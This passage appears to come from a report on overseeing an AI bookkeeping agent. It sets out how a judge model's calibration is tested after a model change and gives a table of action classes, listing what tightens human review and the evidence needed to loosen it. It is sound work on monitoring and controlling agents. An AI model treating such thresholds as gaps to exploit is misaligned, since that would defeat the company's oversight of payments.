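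Checking fifty corrections is a useful first test after a change of model. At a threshold of 0.98, the company should expect no more than about one error. If the judge overstates the new agent's chances of being right by 14 percentage points, the company will probably find about eight. Fifty checks cost $400 and will reveal an overstatement that large, but they can't confirm that the calibration is right.

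### Triggers and permitted changes

The company can write down its rules before it needs them. The figures below are based on this report's invented costs, so another company would have to calculate its own.

| Class of action | What tightens the gate, and how | Minimum evidence for loosening | Permitted loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, reading records | The tool gains a way to write or send: reclassify it before the next use | None | None needed |
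| R1, ledger corrections, now at 0.98 | Two errors in a weekly audit of 50: review everything below 0.99 for a week. A failed restore: treat as R3 | The daily check finds 30 of 40 planted errors | Back to 0.95. Going lower also requires a sequential test that includes held corrections |
| R2, scheduled payments with a cancellation fee | Fees exceed the monthly budget: ask every time | 296 checked actions without an error, for a 2% limit | A larger budget for fees |
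| R3, entries in a tax return | A person already approves each one | A tested undo that needs no outsider | Reclassification only |
| R4, up to $400 to an account on file | One wrong payment: review all of them until somebody finds the cause | 296 checked payments without an error, or 364 correct ones with one error | Running without review, with a weekly limit per supplier |
| R4, larger payments to an account on file | A person already approves each one | About 3,000 checked payments without an error, for a 0.2% limit | A higher limit on the amount, one step at a time |
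| R4, new accounts and emails to suppliers | A person already approves each one | No error rate is enough | None |
| Any class, after a new model, prompt or tool | Return to review | The new agent passes the tests on old invoices, then the evidence above on new actions | The previous threshold |
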